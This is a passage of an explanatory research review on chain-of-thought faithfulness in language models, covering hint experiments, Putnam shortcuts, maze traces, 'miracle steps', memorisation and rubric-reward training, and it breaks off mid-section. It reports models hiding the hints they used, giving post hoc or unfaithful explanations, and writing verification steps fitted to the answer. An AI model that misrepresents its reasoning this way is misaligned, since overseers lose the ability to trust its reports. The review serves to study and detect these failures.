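A reasoning model may keep writing steps after its answer has settled. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) locates the point in each chain of reasoning where the text so far is enough to reproduce the final answer. When the researchers corrupted 20% of the text before that point in chains from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs. When they corrupted only numbers after that point, it stayed the same in 95%.

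The later text often contained what looked like checks of the answer. A genuine check that finds no problem also leaves the answer unchanged, but the model usually kept its answer even when its checks contained wrong numbers. A grader who counts every uncorrected error in the long working could therefore mark a solution as flawed for a mistake that had almost no chance of affecting the answer.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested eight open models and found that late steps were mostly padding on tasks where the model settled on an answer early. On tasks where the model was still working out the answer, removing late steps cut meaningful computation.

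*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measured how often individual steps were necessary. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest rate in the paper's main comparison, at 88%, whereas Grok-4's steps were mostly unnecessary even though it was trained to reason. Kimi-K2.5's rate was 1% on mathematics but much higher when it sorted news stories by topic (the paper gives both 39% and 63%). A low rate can also come from redundancy. If a model calculates the 13 cm side twice, removing either calculation may leave the answer unchanged even though the model needed one of them.

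*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) is more directly relevant to correct answers. For each pair of model and dataset, the experimenters sampled 50 correct responses and replaced the chain with dots or with a version containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer. They conclude that models often reason post hoc on these tasks. But the original chains could have been valid, so the results don't measure how often a flawed chain accompanies a correct answer.

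### Hints that the text doesn't mention

In an experiment described by Barez and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct choice always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often then chose that letter on the actual question, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. When the pattern pointed to a wrong option, accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The answers that caused this drop were wrong, so they are not examples of correct answers with flawed reasoning.

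Later tests often use the same design. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) describes one in which a black square marks the correct option in the worked examples but a wrong option in the final question. The influence of a cue that points to a wrong option is easy to detect, but the answers it affects are wrong.

Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning models would acknowledge using an answer planted in the prompt as a hint. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, while Jia and Mu's summary gives a rate below 20%. These rates aren't limited to correct answers, and neither summary gives the number of hint-following answers that were correct. That number could range from none, if every hint was wrong, to all of them, if every hint was right. The rates therefore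 can't be used to calculate the share of correct answers that rested on flawed reasoning.

*Lie to Me* cites a study in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than other models, but the study tested only one type of hint, which relies on a model's tendency to agree with the user.

A chain can also affect the answer without mentioning the hint. In the triangle example, the hint might lead the model to write a wrong sum, which then leads it to answer 32. The working would be incomplete, but the model would still have used it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) tests for this by taking chains that omit the hint, replacing them with dots, and checking whether the answer changes. It argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

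*Legibility is Not Interpretability* suggests that hints often make the written steps less important. Responses without a hint typically contained at least one step that produced a lasting change of 0.1 or more in the model's estimated chance of success, but most responses with a hint contained no such step.

### The same answer to opposite questions

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of factual questions whose answers had to be opposite, and asked each question ten times. For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and then the reverse. When they collected 200 responses per question, the model answered "no" 198 times to the first question and 126 times to the second.

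A typical response to the first question correctly stated that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. A typical response to the second stated that "south of" has no useful meaning for places so far apart. The model seems to have had some tendency to answer no and to have produced different arguments for that answer.

The researchers flagged a pair only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the model also favoured the wrong answer across similar questions. The share of pairs flagged ranged from 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. Between a quarter and three quarters of the answers in any flagged pair must therefore be correct, and exactly half are correct if the model always answers "no".

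Many of those correct answers may come with sound written steps. The hemisphere argument is valid even if Gemini would have answered "no" anyway, so such a response wouldn't raise the share of correct answers with flawed steps.

Another possible explanation is that changing the order of the places or films in a question might change which facts a model recalls, and the written steps could then produce the answer from the wrong facts. This fits fairly well with 52% of the flagged pairs in the typical model, which involved inconsistent facts but no change of argument. It doesn't fit another 18%, which involved a change of argument but no inconsistent facts. The researchers also found signs of the bias in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began, though this doesn't prove that the bias caused the answer.

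### Illogical shortcuts on Putnam problems

In their second experiment, Arcuschin and colleagues examined only correct answers. They used 215 problems from the Putnam, a very difficult university mathematics competition, and left out problems whose answers were easy to guess. A judge model looked for clearly invalid steps that the solution depended on but never retracted or acknowledged. One of the researchers then checked every solution the judge flagged.

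| Model | Correct answers | Confirmed shortcuts | Share | Flagged by a second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69 | 13 | 19% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 114 | 5 | 4% | 23% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 81 | 3 | 4% | 28% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 172 | 2 | 1% | 10% |
| Qwen 72B | 41 or 51 | 10 | 20–24% | 43% |
| QwQ 32B | 115 | 1 | 1% | 17% |

The published shares for the two Qwen models are 8.7% and 2.4%, but each seems to have been calculated using the other model's number of correct answers. The table uses counts from elsewhere in the paper, which has two different totals for Qwen 72B. The last column appears to contain flags that nobody had checked by hand, so the gap between the two columns shows how much human review changes the results. The thinking models have fewer shortcuts in both columns.

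One example problem is to find the positive integers n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for n = 1, tried one set of numbers for n = 2, and wrote that "careful examination" ruled out all larger n. Its answer, n = 1, is correct, but a real proof takes only a few lines. For n of 3 or more, a, b and c must all be even, so halving them repeatedly would give an endless series of smaller solutions, which is impossible. A similar argument using divisibility by 3 works for n = 2.

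Arcuschin and colleagues call these shortcuts unfaithful, but an invalid step can still be the one the model used, as another of their examples shows. The problem is to find the sum of 2ᵃ/(3ᵇ5ᶜ) over all whole-number side lengths a, b and c that form a triangle. Claude started by summing over all positive integers, which meant adding 2 + 4 + 8 and so on forever. This sum is infinite, but Claude applied a formula that works only for convergent series and got −2. Its final answer, 17/21, was correct.

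The mistake cancels out if the model then uses the same formula to subtract the combinations that don't form triangles. For any fixed b and c, side a must be less than b + c. The formula gives −2 for all values of a and −2ᵇ⁺ᶜ for those that are too large. Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$-2-(-2^{b+c}) = 2^{b+c}-2 = 2+4+\dots+2^{b+c-1}$$

which is exactly the finite sum needed. Removing all three kinds of impossible triangle in this way gives

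$$-\frac14+\frac43-\frac{3}{14}-\frac{5}{84}=\frac{17}{21}$$

The printed excerpt omits the middle of Claude's solution, so we can't be certain that the model did this. If it did, the solution is invalid but probably faithful, like its solution to the point-reflection problem.

The researchers also asked the models to assess their own steps in a separate conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking labelled 17 of its 21 confirmed bad steps as illogical and flagged only 88 of its other 1,240 steps. It could therefore usually identify the bad steps when asked, but this doesn't establish that it had recognised them as bad while writing the solution.

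The shortcuts tended to recur. The researchers generated two new solutions to each of the 13 problems on which Claude had used a shortcut. Of these 26 solutions, 17 contained a shortcut. Only 5 of those 17 had the correct answer, compared with 8 of the 9 without a shortcut. Shortcuts also appeared on problems from the 2024 exam, which took place after the models' stated training cutoffs, so memorised solutions are unlikely to explain all of them.

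### Do the steps have to make sense?

Some researchers changed the examples given to models instead of the steps the models wrote. In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's Codex three worked examples before each question from BIG-Bench Hard. The examples had correct answers but nonsensical reasoning, such as "If tomorrow is 11/12/2019, then today is 11/12/2018." Codex did almost as well with these as with valid examples, and better than with examples that contained only answers.

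Codex may still have reasoned validly. Schaeffer and colleagues scored only the final answers and didn't report how many correct ones followed flawed steps. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) reported an earlier experiment of the same kind, in which the steps models wrote after invalid examples generally looked the same as those they wrote after valid ones. The models may therefore have learned what format to use from the examples and already known how to reason about the questions.

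Schaeffer and colleagues also found errors in examples that other researchers had written by hand and believed to be valid. In one, the writer changed −41 × −3 into −61 × −3 but still gave 123, the correct answer to the original multiplication, so people also write flawed solutions with correct answers.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. The models learned to write a trace before each path, listing the cells that A*, a standard search algorithm, would explore. The researchers could check every step with a program, which avoids the uncertainty of human or model judges.

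A model trained on correct traces found a valid path in 79.9% of new mazes of the same type. A model trained on traces swapped between mazes, so that each trace was unrelated to its problem, found a valid path in 83.3%. A model trained without traces found one in 10.0%. Every correct path from the model trained on swapped traces came with an invalid trace.

The swapped model may have learned to use the extra tokens for computation unrelated to their meaning. Lanham and colleagues found no such benefit from dots, but their model hadn't been trained to use them. The maze result also doesn't show whether the normally trained model relied on its traces, because the researchers didn't alter those traces before it answered.

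They also tested a normally trained model on longer searches, measuring accuracy and the flawed share at several difficulty levels with the same task and grader. The last column is β, the chance that an attempt without a sound solution still ends in a correct answer.

| Length of the correct trace, in tokens | Correct paths | Flawed share | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 72.8% | 7% | 15% |
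| 1,000–3,500 | 67.8% | 12% | 20% |
| 3,500–4,000 | 35.0% | 38% | 17% |
| 4,000–4,500 | 16.2% | 48% | 9% |

The flawed share rose sevenfold because sound solutions became much rarer, while β did not rise overall. One invalid operation makes a trace of thousands of tokens flawed, so longer traces would be flawed more often even at a constant error rate per step.

Further training that rewarded only correct paths had a different effect on a model trained on cave-like mazes. Its accuracy on such mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Per 100 mazes, correct paths with valid traces fell from about 46 to 39, while those with invalid traces rose from about 11 to 50. β rose from about 20% to 82%, so the model had become much better at finding paths without valid traces. But the traces of the model trained on the other type of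 maze remained almost entirely valid on mazes of that type.

### How to test a flawed-but-correct solution

Most of these experiments damage a chain of reasoning that was originally sound, or don't check whether it was sound. To learn whether a flaw the model produced on its own contributed to a correct answer, an experimenter would have to edit the flawed step.

Correcting the flaw doesn't always show whether the model relied on its written steps. In the point-reflection problem, the model undid two rounds instead of six, which happened to give the same answer, (−7, −1). Correcting the count to six would therefore leave the answer unchanged even if the model followed every written step. A better edit would make it undo only one round, because a model that relies on the text should then answer (7, 3). In the triangle solution with the 16 cm side, the experimenter could change 16 to 20 and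 see whether the model still answers 30 instead of 37.

The edit has to lead to a different answer when a reader follows the text literally, and the answer format has to allow that answer. This is difficult when the flaw is a missing argument, because there is no false line to change. In the Putnam problem, the experimenter could instead write that the test for n = 2 succeeded. If the model still answered that only n = 1 works, the failed test probably wasn't the reason for its answer.

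Although models have been found to follow their steps more often on hard problems, most flawed-but-correct solutions to those problems may still come from getting around the flawed step. Suppose a model makes a damaging mistake in 100 solutions, follows it in 60 and gets around it in 40. If all of the 40 reach the correct answer but only one in 20 of the 60 does, there will be 43 correct answers, and only three will come from following the mistake. Looking only at correct answers therefore selects mostly cases in which the model got around the mistake. This calculation doesn't apply to harmless slips or unproved guesses, because following them may lead to the correct answer much more often.

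If an edit to the written steps should have changed the answer but didn't, the model must have reached the answer another way. It could have memorized the answer, recalculated it from the question or silently corrected the edited line, and the unchanged answer doesn't show which.

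## When the steps fail, where does the right answer come from?

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Yuan, Mang and colleagues studied how a model reached correct answers through flawed reasoning in solutions that no experimenter had edited. They used 170 problems: 50 from MATH, 50 from OlympiadBench, 30 from the 2024 AIME and 40 from the AMC. Gemini 2.5 Pro read four solutions to each problem and drafted a list of the ways bad reasoning can still end in a correct answer. Four PhD students then judged the solutions, sorted the flawed ones by type, and described any flaw that didn't fit the list.

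The final classification for one 4-billion-parameter model has six types and 131 cases. The examples come from the instructions Yuan and colleagues gave to Gemini.

| Type of flaw | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked precondition | 34 | Divides by a variable without ruling out zero |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Gets a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the question asks for numerator plus denominator, which is 29 either way |
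| Overgeneralising from cases | 21 | Tests a few small values and declares that there are no other solutions |
| Unexplained jump (a "miracle step") | 21 | Derives −827, then writes 73 |
| Unverified assumption | 18 | Assumes that an unknown function must be linear |
| Harmless error | 15 | Rounds too early, but the final answer needs only one decimal place |

Unchecked preconditions, overgeneralisations and unverified assumptions make up 73 of the 131 cases, or 56%. The paper doesn't group them, but in all three the model relies on a claim it never established, and the claim is usually true for the problem at hand. A reader who grants the claim and follows the rest of the steps will get the same answer.

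Sometimes the claim is false and still does no damage. Suppose a problem states that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all real numbers and that f(1) = 2, and asks for f(3). A model that assumes f is linear gets f(x) = 2x and answers 6. The assumption is wrong, because this equation also has very irregular solutions that aren't linear. But every solution satisfies

$$f(3) = f(1) + f(1) + f(1) = 6$$

so the answer is correct for all of them.

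### Why coincidences are so common

The 22 coincidences are too many for pure guessing on problems with a wide range of answers, though they look like the best candidates for random error. Even if all 680 solutions had ended on a random whole number from 0 to 999, we would expect fewer than one to be correct. Many MATH and AMC answers are small numbers, which makes a chance match more likely. A wrong method can also share enough structure with the right one to make a match likely.

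Yuan and colleagues describe coincidences such as a wrong analysis of a game that still gives the right count. This can easily happen with a problem from the 2024 AIME, in which two players take turns removing one or four tokens from a pile, and whoever takes the last token wins. The task is to count the pile sizes up to 2024 for which the second player can force a win. These are the sizes that leave a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 5. Remainder 0 occurs 404 times and every other remainder occurs 405 times, so the answer is 809. A model that wrongly chose remainders 0 and 1, 0 and 3, or 0 and 4 would also get 809.

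### A jump from −827 to 73

The 21 unexplained jumps are the cases in which the written steps don't lead to the answer. The example in the table is from the problem about who owns candy hearts and three other items in a town of 900 people. The number X who own all four must satisfy 1119 − 3X = 900. The model set the same expression equal to 3600 instead of 900, correctly solved that wrong equation to get X = −827, and then gave the correct answer, 73.

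The number of people can't be negative, so there was good reason to reject −827. But nothing the model wrote produces 73. It might have memorized the answer from its training data, or it might have redone the calculation internally with 900 on the right-hand side, which takes one subtraction and one division.

### Can the model answer without any steps?

To test whether the model was recalling answers, Yuan and colleagues had it answer each problem with no working. The correct answer was among its 64 top-ranked guesses for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the dataset. Picking 64 different numbers at random from the AIME's 1,000 possible answers would include the correct one 6.4% of the time.

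So the model's guesses contain information about the answer, but the model needn't have memorized it. The question can show whether the answer is likely to be a small integer, an even number or a fraction, and 64 sensible guesses can cover many of the remaining possibilities. A fairer baseline than random numbers would be how often one problem's 64 guesses include the correct answer to a different problem of the same kind.

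Having the answer somewhere among 64 guesses is also much weaker than being able to give it. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, removed the whole chain of thought from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and forced it to answer at once. It got none of the AIME problems right, and 33% of those from MATH. When they kept only the first part of the chain for the 2024 AIME, accuracy closely followed how often the correct answer had already appeared in the text:

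| Part of the chain kept | Correct answer already in the text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First 25% | 16% | 13% |
| First 50% | 38% | 33% |
| First 75% | 68% | 60% |

If this model had usually known its AIME answers from the start, it should have been able to give some of them before reaching them in its solutions. But the experiment covers all of its solutions, and recall could still matter in the minority that contain jumps. A weak memory of the answer might also help a model choose between a few candidates once it has done some of the work, even if it can't produce the answer without that work.

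He and colleagues interpret the 33% on MATH as the share of problems that the model can solve without step-by-step computation. The model could then be calculating these answers rather than remembering them, since a language model does a limited amount of calculation each time it produces a token, and some MATH problems may need no more than that. But recalling an answer doesn't need more than that either, so their experiment can't distinguish calculation from recall.

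### Are unexplained jumps recalled answers?

The most specific evidence for recall comes from comparing types of flaw. The correct answer was among the 64 guesses for 83% of the problems on which the model made an unexplained jump, compared with 63% for other flaws. This would be expected if the model jumped to answers it had already partly memorised. Yuan and colleagues describe the link to memorisation as correlational and acknowledge that it remains indirect without full knowledge of the training data.

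The 20-point gap could plausibly be due to chance if it comes from the 21 jumps and 110 other flaws in the classified sample. Several of the solutions may also be attempts at the same problem, which would make the evidence weaker.

There is also no matching figure for sound solutions, which makes the 83% hard to interpret. If the correct answer was also among the guesses for 83% of the problems that the model solved properly, the probe would mostly be identifying problems that are easy for this model, and having the answer available wouldn't explain why only some solutions contain jumps. If the figure for equally difficult problems with sound solutions were only 50%, the case for recall would be much stronger.

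*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) tests whether a chain of reasoning was necessary by having the model answer five times without reasoning. The original chain counts as necessary only if at least four of the five answers are wrong. The researchers used the test to exclude unnecessary chains from their study. It would also work well for comparing how often the chain is necessary in sound solutions and in solutions with jumps, matched by how often the model gets each problem right.

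Memorisation is possible on these benchmarks. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether they could write the rest word for word. The table shows how often the models succeeded.

| Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
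| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Mathematical skill doesn't enable a model to complete dozens of half-finished problems word for word. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH problems. Wu and colleagues report similar results for Qwen3, the family that Yuan and colleagues used. Three of the four problem sources in the classification appear in the upper rows of the table.

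But memorisation doesn't have to produce jumps. Wu and colleagues inspected several of Qwen's correct answers and found coherent chains of reasoning. They suspect that the training data included full solutions as well as answers. A model that has memorised a full solution can write out sound steps, so a problem's presence in the training data can't by itself explain a jump to the answer.

A cleaner test would use problems written after the model's release. If jumps were much rarer among correct answers to new problems of the same difficulty, that would suggest the model had been recalling specific problems. If they were equally common, silent calculation or educated guessing would be more likely.

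### Leading models on 32 problems

Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the gap between correct answers and correct reasoning widens as models grow, but *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) finds that it shrinks for the best and largest models. The gap still existed in the leading models of 2025. Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on a "challenge set" of 32 problems with reasoning turned on. Each model wrote one solution per problem, and people graded every solution.

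One problem asks how many pairs of positive numbers satisfy

$$(1+2a)(2+2b)(2a+b) = 32ab$$

The answer is 1, because only the pair a = 1/2 and b = 1 works. Claude found this pair by trial, reported that some alternatives had failed, and claimed that there were no others. GPT-5 ignored the case of a zero denominator while simplifying, and o4-mini made an error when substituting variables. The three models made different mistakes on a question whose answer is easy to guess.

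Another problem builds a triangle of numbers with 1s at both ends of each row. Each entry in between is one more than the sum of the two entries above it. The task is to find the last digit of the sum of row 2023. Gemini and Claude found that this digit is the same for rows 1 and 21 and concluded, without proof, that the last digits repeat every 20 rows.

They do repeat every 20 rows, but one match isn't enough to show it. Rows 1 and 7 also have the same last digit, and anyone who concluded from this that the digits repeat every six rows would answer 1 instead of 5. Fortunately, the gap is easy to fill. If S(n) is the sum of row n, then

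$$S(n+1) = 2S(n) + n - 1$$

so the next last digit depends only on the last digits of S(n) and n. Both are the same at rows 1 and 21, and everything after that must repeat. The models' claim needed about one more line, so this flaw is serious by the standards of a proof and quite small by the standards of a contest that asks only for a number.

Some solutions were also hard to grade. o4-mini's were so brief that the graders sometimes couldn't tell whether its method was valid, and Yuan and colleagues say this may have raised its flawed share. On a geometry problem that places D, E, C and F on one line, the graders marked all four models down for not considering other orders of the points, although many contestants would take the listed order as given.

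The rates from this test don't apply to mathematics problems in general, because the challenge set consists of problems that tend to lead to flawed solutions. If a model wrote flawed-but-correct solutions to 32 of 1,000 problems, a test on those 32 alone would give a flawed share of 100%. The test does show that strong models still made the same types of mistakes as the small one.

### Rewarding the steps instead of the answer

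Yuan and colleagues also tried to remove the flaws through training. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a 10-point rubric for each training problem. In their sample rubric, a student has to prove that four points form a square. Showing only that the sides are equal doesn't earn full marks, because the shape could be a rhombus. The researchers trained a separate 4-billion-parameter model to imitate Gemini's marking and used its scores as the reward. The baseline started from the same model as the rubric-trained one and used the same roughly 9,000 problems, but its reward depended only on the final answer.

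After training, Gemini sorted the flawed-but-correct solutions of both models by type. The paper gives exact counts for four of the six types.

| Type of flaw | Answer-only reward | Rubric reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained jump | 175 | 50 | −71% |
| Unchecked precondition | 232 | 113 | −51% |
| Unverified assumption | 213 | 167 | −22% |
| Harmless error | 67 | 118 | +76% |

The rise in harmless errors isn't necessarily bad, because the rubric-trained model wrote longer solutions with more checking, which gave it more chances to make small mistakes. On the point-reflection problem, where the baseline had undone two rounds instead of six, the rubric-trained model proved that two rounds return any point to its starting position, and its answer, (−7, −1), followed immediately.

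The model then checked the answer round by round and made two mistakes. It wrote that (−7, −1) moves to (7, 1), when the correct point is (7, 3). From (7, 1) the next point would be (−7, 1), but the model wrote (−7, −1), the point it needed for the check to succeed. The proof is sound without the check, so the mistakes don't affect the solution, but they suggest that the model wrote part of its check to fit the answer.

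The fall in the other types is less impressive than it looks, because the comparison leaves out the flaws that training would be least likely to reduce. Yuan and colleagues excluded flawed solutions that Gemini had given full marks under the rubric, because they judged that a rubric reward could never have corrected them. This is reasonable for measuring the flaws that the reward can detect.

People read a sample of both models' solutions, four per problem from each model, and their labels show a much smaller improvement.

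| | Answer-only reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions with a correct answer | 403 | 457 |
| Sound | 251 | 304 |
| Flawed | 152 | 153 |
| Flawed share | 38% | 33% |

The rubric-trained model wrote about a fifth more sound solutions and almost the same number of flawed ones. If both models attempted the same problems, the chance of a sound solution, s, went up, while the chance of a flawed success, l, didn't change. The difference between the two flawed shares is small enough to be random variation. The flaws may still have become less serious, with fewer jumps and more harmless slips, but these totals don't separate the types of flaw.

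### How good was the judge?

Gemini's judgments can be checked against the same human labels. Yuan and colleagues say it makes "very few spurious accusations", but their 98.1% precision figure is for the solutions Gemini accepted, not the ones it flagged. Gemini caught 295 of the 304 flawed solutions (97%) and wrongly flagged 93 of the 555 sound ones (17%).

| Problems | Correct answers | Flawed, according to people | Flawed share | Flagged by Gemini | Sound solutions among those flagged |
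|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 316 | 44 | 14% | 94 | 50 |
| AIME 2024 | 71 | 29 | 41% | 36 | 8 |
| AMC | 236 | 107 | 45% | 122 | 17 |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 124 | 53% | 136 | 18 |

On MATH, where flaws were rarest, more than half of the solutions Gemini flagged as flawed were sound, so its figures for flawed solutions in the training experiment probably include many sound ones.

The main result of the training experiment is measured with a checked version of pass@N, which counts a problem as solved only if Gemini accepts at least one of N solutions as sound. With 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 AIME problems, the checked score rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, or from 8 problems to about 19. Because one accepted solution is enough, wrongly rejecting some of a model's many sound solutions affects this score less than wrongly accepting a flawed one. If a model reaches the correct answer to a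 problem 50 times, always by flawed reasoning, a judge with an independent 5% chance of missing the flaw in each solution has a 92% chance of accepting at least one.

Gemini missed 8 of the baseline's 152 flawed solutions and only 1 of the rubric-trained model's 153. If those rates also hold for the AIME, missed flaws inflated the baseline's score more than the rubric-trained model's, so they can't explain the improvement. The low miss rate also makes it less likely that the rubric-trained model, which learned from Gemini's grades, learned to write flawed solutions that Gemini passes. But the human sample includes only 29 flawed AIME solutions across both models, and the checked score depends on rare successes among a thousand attempts, most of which no human read.

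## Is it a reasoning shortcut, random error or strict grading?

Yuan and colleagues' baseline model was rewarded only for correct final answers. Researchers in neuro-symbolic learning often train their systems similarly, and have worked out how such training can produce right answers from wrong intermediate results.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, study systems in which a neural network reads an input, such as a photograph, and outputs concepts, such as "red light" or "pedestrian". Fixed logical rules then turn the concepts into a label, such as "stop". The developer writes the rules and supplies the correct labels for training, but usually not the correct concepts, so the network has to learn the concepts from the labels.

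In one of their examples, a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights will still get every label right. If someone reuses its concepts in an autonomous ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will also ignore pedestrians.

### Swapping 0 and 1

The smallest example uses the "exclusive or" (XOR) rule. An input shows two digits, each 0 or 1, and the label is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Suppose the network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

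| True digits | Correct label | Digits the network reads | Label from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The network misreads every digit and gets every label right. More training examples wouldn't help, because the table already contains every possible input.

Marconato and colleagues define a reasoning shortcut as a way of assigning concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts. They also show how to count the shortcuts. Let g be the true concepts, m(g) the concepts that the network outputs, and r the rule that turns concepts into a label. In the simplest setting, every map m that satisfies

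$$r(m(g)) = r(g) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}$$

fits the labels perfectly. With two digits, the network can map each of the four pairs to either of the two pairs that have the same label. That gives 2⁴ = 16 perfect solutions, and 15 of them are shortcuts.

Their own XOR experiment used three digits. They trained three kinds of system until they had 30 models of each that fitted the labels almost perfectly. All of these models had learned a shortcut, but none did when the network was forced to read each digit separately. With three digits, a model that mistook every 0 for a 1 and every 1 for a 0 would get the label wrong, because the swap reverses it. With two digits, the model would still get the label right, even if it read each digit separately.

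*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries like this one, where exchanging two concepts leaves every rule satisfied. A second task can break the symmetry. In one experiment by Marconato and colleagues, a system learned to add handwritten digits and scored 99.5 out of 100 on the sums but 0.0 on the digits. When it had to learn sums and products together, it scored 100.0 on the labels and 99.8 on the digits.

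### How well do language models fit this picture?

The resemblance is clearest when developers reward a language model only for its final answers. Many chains of thought can end in the same answer, just as several pairs of digits can have the same label, and the reward doesn't distinguish between those chains.

But no fixed rule forces a language model's answer to follow from its steps. In the neuro-symbolic system, the label depends on the input only through the concepts. A language model still has the question as input when it generates its answer, so the answer can bypass the steps in between. In the triangle solution with the 16 cm side, a fixed rule applied to the written steps would have given 33, not 30.

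A neuro-symbolic shortcut is therefore invalid but faithful, because its concepts are wrong but do produce the label. The point-reflection solution, in which the model's miscounting led to the correct answer, fits this description much better than the triangle solution does.

A neuro-symbolic shortcut is also consistent, so a network that has swapped 0 and 1 swaps them every time. A language model that writes 16 for the third side of a triangle may well write 13 for the same side on the next attempt. Language models also start from human text, in which words and numbers already have meanings, and this works a little like labelling the concepts. When Marconato and colleagues labelled the concepts in a set of real driving scenes, the concept score rose from 39.4 to 60.5, while the driving-decision score fell slightly, from 71.4 to 68.2.

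The closest match in mathematics may be o4-mini's claim that a symmetric expression must be largest when all its variables are equal. "Symmetric" doesn't mean that, but the claim fits many contest problems. The related expression ab + bc + cd + de + ea exposes the mistake, just as multiplication exposed the misread digits. But nobody has shown that o4-mini applies the rule consistently, so even this is only an analogy.

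Marconato and colleagues expected shortcuts to affect some purely neural models too, and *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) discusses them in neural models that predict through concepts. Neither shows that these shortcuts occur in a chain of thought. For language models, it is more useful to define a shortcut more loosely, as a repeatable way of avoiding the required reasoning.

### What each explanation predicts

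| Test | Repeatable shortcut | Random error | Strict grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample new solutions to the same problem | The same flaw recurs | The flaws vary | The same omission may recur |
| Train on final answers only | The flaw survives if it usually gives the right answer | Errors that spoil the answer become rarer | The omission survives, because it costs nothing |
| Alter the problem | Accuracy falls where the shortcut no longer works | Accuracy stays about the same | Accuracy stays about the same |
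| Ask for the missing argument | The model often can't give one | The model can usually correct the error | The model can usually give one |

No single test can distinguish these three explanations. A flaw that recurs when the model attempts the problem again could be a shortcut or a harmless habit, such as leaving out an easy line of algebra. Altering the problem can tell these two apart, but only if the shortcut fails on the altered version.

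Random errors should also rarely produce the answer, though they can accompany a correct one.

### Does the same flaw come back?

Resampling suggests different causes for different kinds of problem. Arcuschin and colleagues found shortcuts in 17 of 26 new solutions to Putnam problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had previously answered correctly by an illogical shortcut. That is too many for occasional slips, although a new shortcut may not be the same as the old one. In multi-hop questions, Ishii and colleagues found that a supporting fact that changed between attempts was a useful sign that a solution with a correct answer had flawed reasoning, as would be expected if the factual errors were random.

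Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, ran two altered problems 20 times each. One of the original problems is to find the probability that three people chosen from ten at a round table are sitting in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the altered version, the three people present in order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must therefore sit in the middle, which happens in a third of the consecutive seatings, so the answer is 1/36.

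Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in 10 of the 20 runs. In 3 of the 10 failures, it reduced the new condition to the old one and solved the original problem. The other altered problem asks for the smallest whole number that satisfies an equation, where the original asked for all such numbers. o1-mini failed in 5 of 20 runs, and in each failure it listed all the solutions (10 and 13) instead of only 10.

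So a model can make the same mistake repeatedly, and o1-mini made no other kind on this problem. But all these mistakes led to wrong answers, and two problems can't show how common the pattern is. The mistakes also wouldn't have been flaws in the original problems, where only sitting together mattered and listing every solution was correct. They are evidence that models apply familiar methods to problems where those methods don't work. This could plausibly produce correct answers with flawed reasoning, but these mistakes don't show how often it does.

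### Changing the numbers

If a model gets an answer by recalling it, changing the numbers in the problem should make it fail. Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025) tested this in *VAR-MATH* on three sets of contest problems. They replaced constants with variables and generated up to five versions of each problem. For example, in a problem about the area of the region defined by ||x| − 1| + ||y| − 1| ≤ 1, they replaced the three 1s with another number.

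They score the results in two ways. The loose score is the average accuracy over the versions. The strict score, which they recommend, counts a problem as solved only if the model gets every version right. The table averages the results for their six 7-billion-parameter models, five of which had further reinforcement learning.

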